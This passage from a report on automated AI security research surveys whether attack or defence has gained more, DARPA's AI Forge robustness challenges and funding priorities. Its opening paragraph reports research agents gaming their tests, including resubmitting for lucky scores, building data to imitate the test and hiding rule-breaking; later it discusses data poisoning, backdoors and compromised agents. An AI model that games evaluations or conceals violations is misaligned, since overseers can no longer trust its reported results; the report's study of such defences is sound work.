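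Automated defence research needs especially good tests, because an agent that is rewarded for its score will look for weaknesses in the test as well as in the model. One team excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the test or hid that they had broken a rule.

### Has attack or defence gained more?

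Automated research has so far helped attack more than defence, at least in ways that anyone can verify. Attacks are easier to verify because running one shows whether it works, while a defence also has to withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet. ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) reports that experts writing for the US National Academies also think attackers have the advantage for now, but they were discussing AI's effect on ordinary cybersecurity.

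However, defenders can use the same tools. A developer has the model's weights and can run attack agents before release, then train the model on the attacks they find, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. Both teams have published their code, so researchers could now make a fairer comparison by running the *Claudini* agents against the models trained by Chen and colleagues' agents.

### What funders and practitioners put first

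The US National Science Foundation asked the National Academies to hold a meeting in April 2026 on research priorities for securing AI systems. Speakers came from companies including Microsoft, Meta and Qualcomm (D'Amico, *Securing AI Systems*, 2026). The agenda (National Academies, *Securing AI Systems*, 2026) had sessions on defining AI security, threat models, adapting older security methods, agents and evaluation. One opening talk was about combining AI with formal methods, and another was about shortening research cycles.

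The agenda shows what people discussed but doesn't record what they agreed on. An issue paper is meant to set out the main knowledge gaps and promising directions, but in August the National Academies' page for *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as in progress.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, lists 15 research challenges in *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams seeking funding. Five of them are on adversarial robustness.

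- **Poisoned training data.** DARPA thinks nobody can guarantee that internet-scale data is clean. It wants ways to limit how much suspect data can influence a model, and tests that reveal a backdoor's effects.
- **Adaptive attackers.** Defences should respond during an attack and make it more expensive, even when the attacker is another AI system.
- **Groups of agents.** The group should still be able to do its main job after an attacker takes over some of its members.
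- **Models that keep learning.** They need to distinguish ordinary changes in their data from planted material, and to remove the planted material without full retraining.
- **Benchmarks.** Results should be credible enough for officials to use when deciding whether to approve a system.

The benchmark challenge is closest to what Schwinn and colleagues want, while the other four are mostly about attacks on real systems. This is unsurprising, since DARPA drew up the list after a workshop with AI companies and defence and intelligence officials. The programme also offers universities access to the large models and computing power that academics usually lack.

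DARPA plans to revise the list every six months. The second version, on a website hosted by GovSignals, has nine challenges. Only two are listed under adversarial robustness. These two cover keeping a system working against adaptive attackers and restoring it after a compromise. Poisoned data and benchmarks no longer have their own headings, though the broader challenges may still cover them. Frequent revision helps funders keep up with new models but makes it harder to build a long record of comparable results like the one for CIFAR-10.

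Other groups also put practical security first. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) begins with protecting agents from outside attack. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes an agenda that Irregular, a security company, wrote with RAND and others, with input from more than 20 experts. The agenda lists policy and cooperation between governments and companies before technical work.

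The Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that philanthropists spend about one dollar on AI safety and security research for every 400 dollars spent on advancing AI capabilities, and that almost none of this philanthropic money reaches work where AI and cybersecurity overlap. It attributes this more to how money is allocated than to a shortage of money. Small exact problems are cheap to study even with little funding, since the full one-token search described above would cost only a few hundred dollars in computing.
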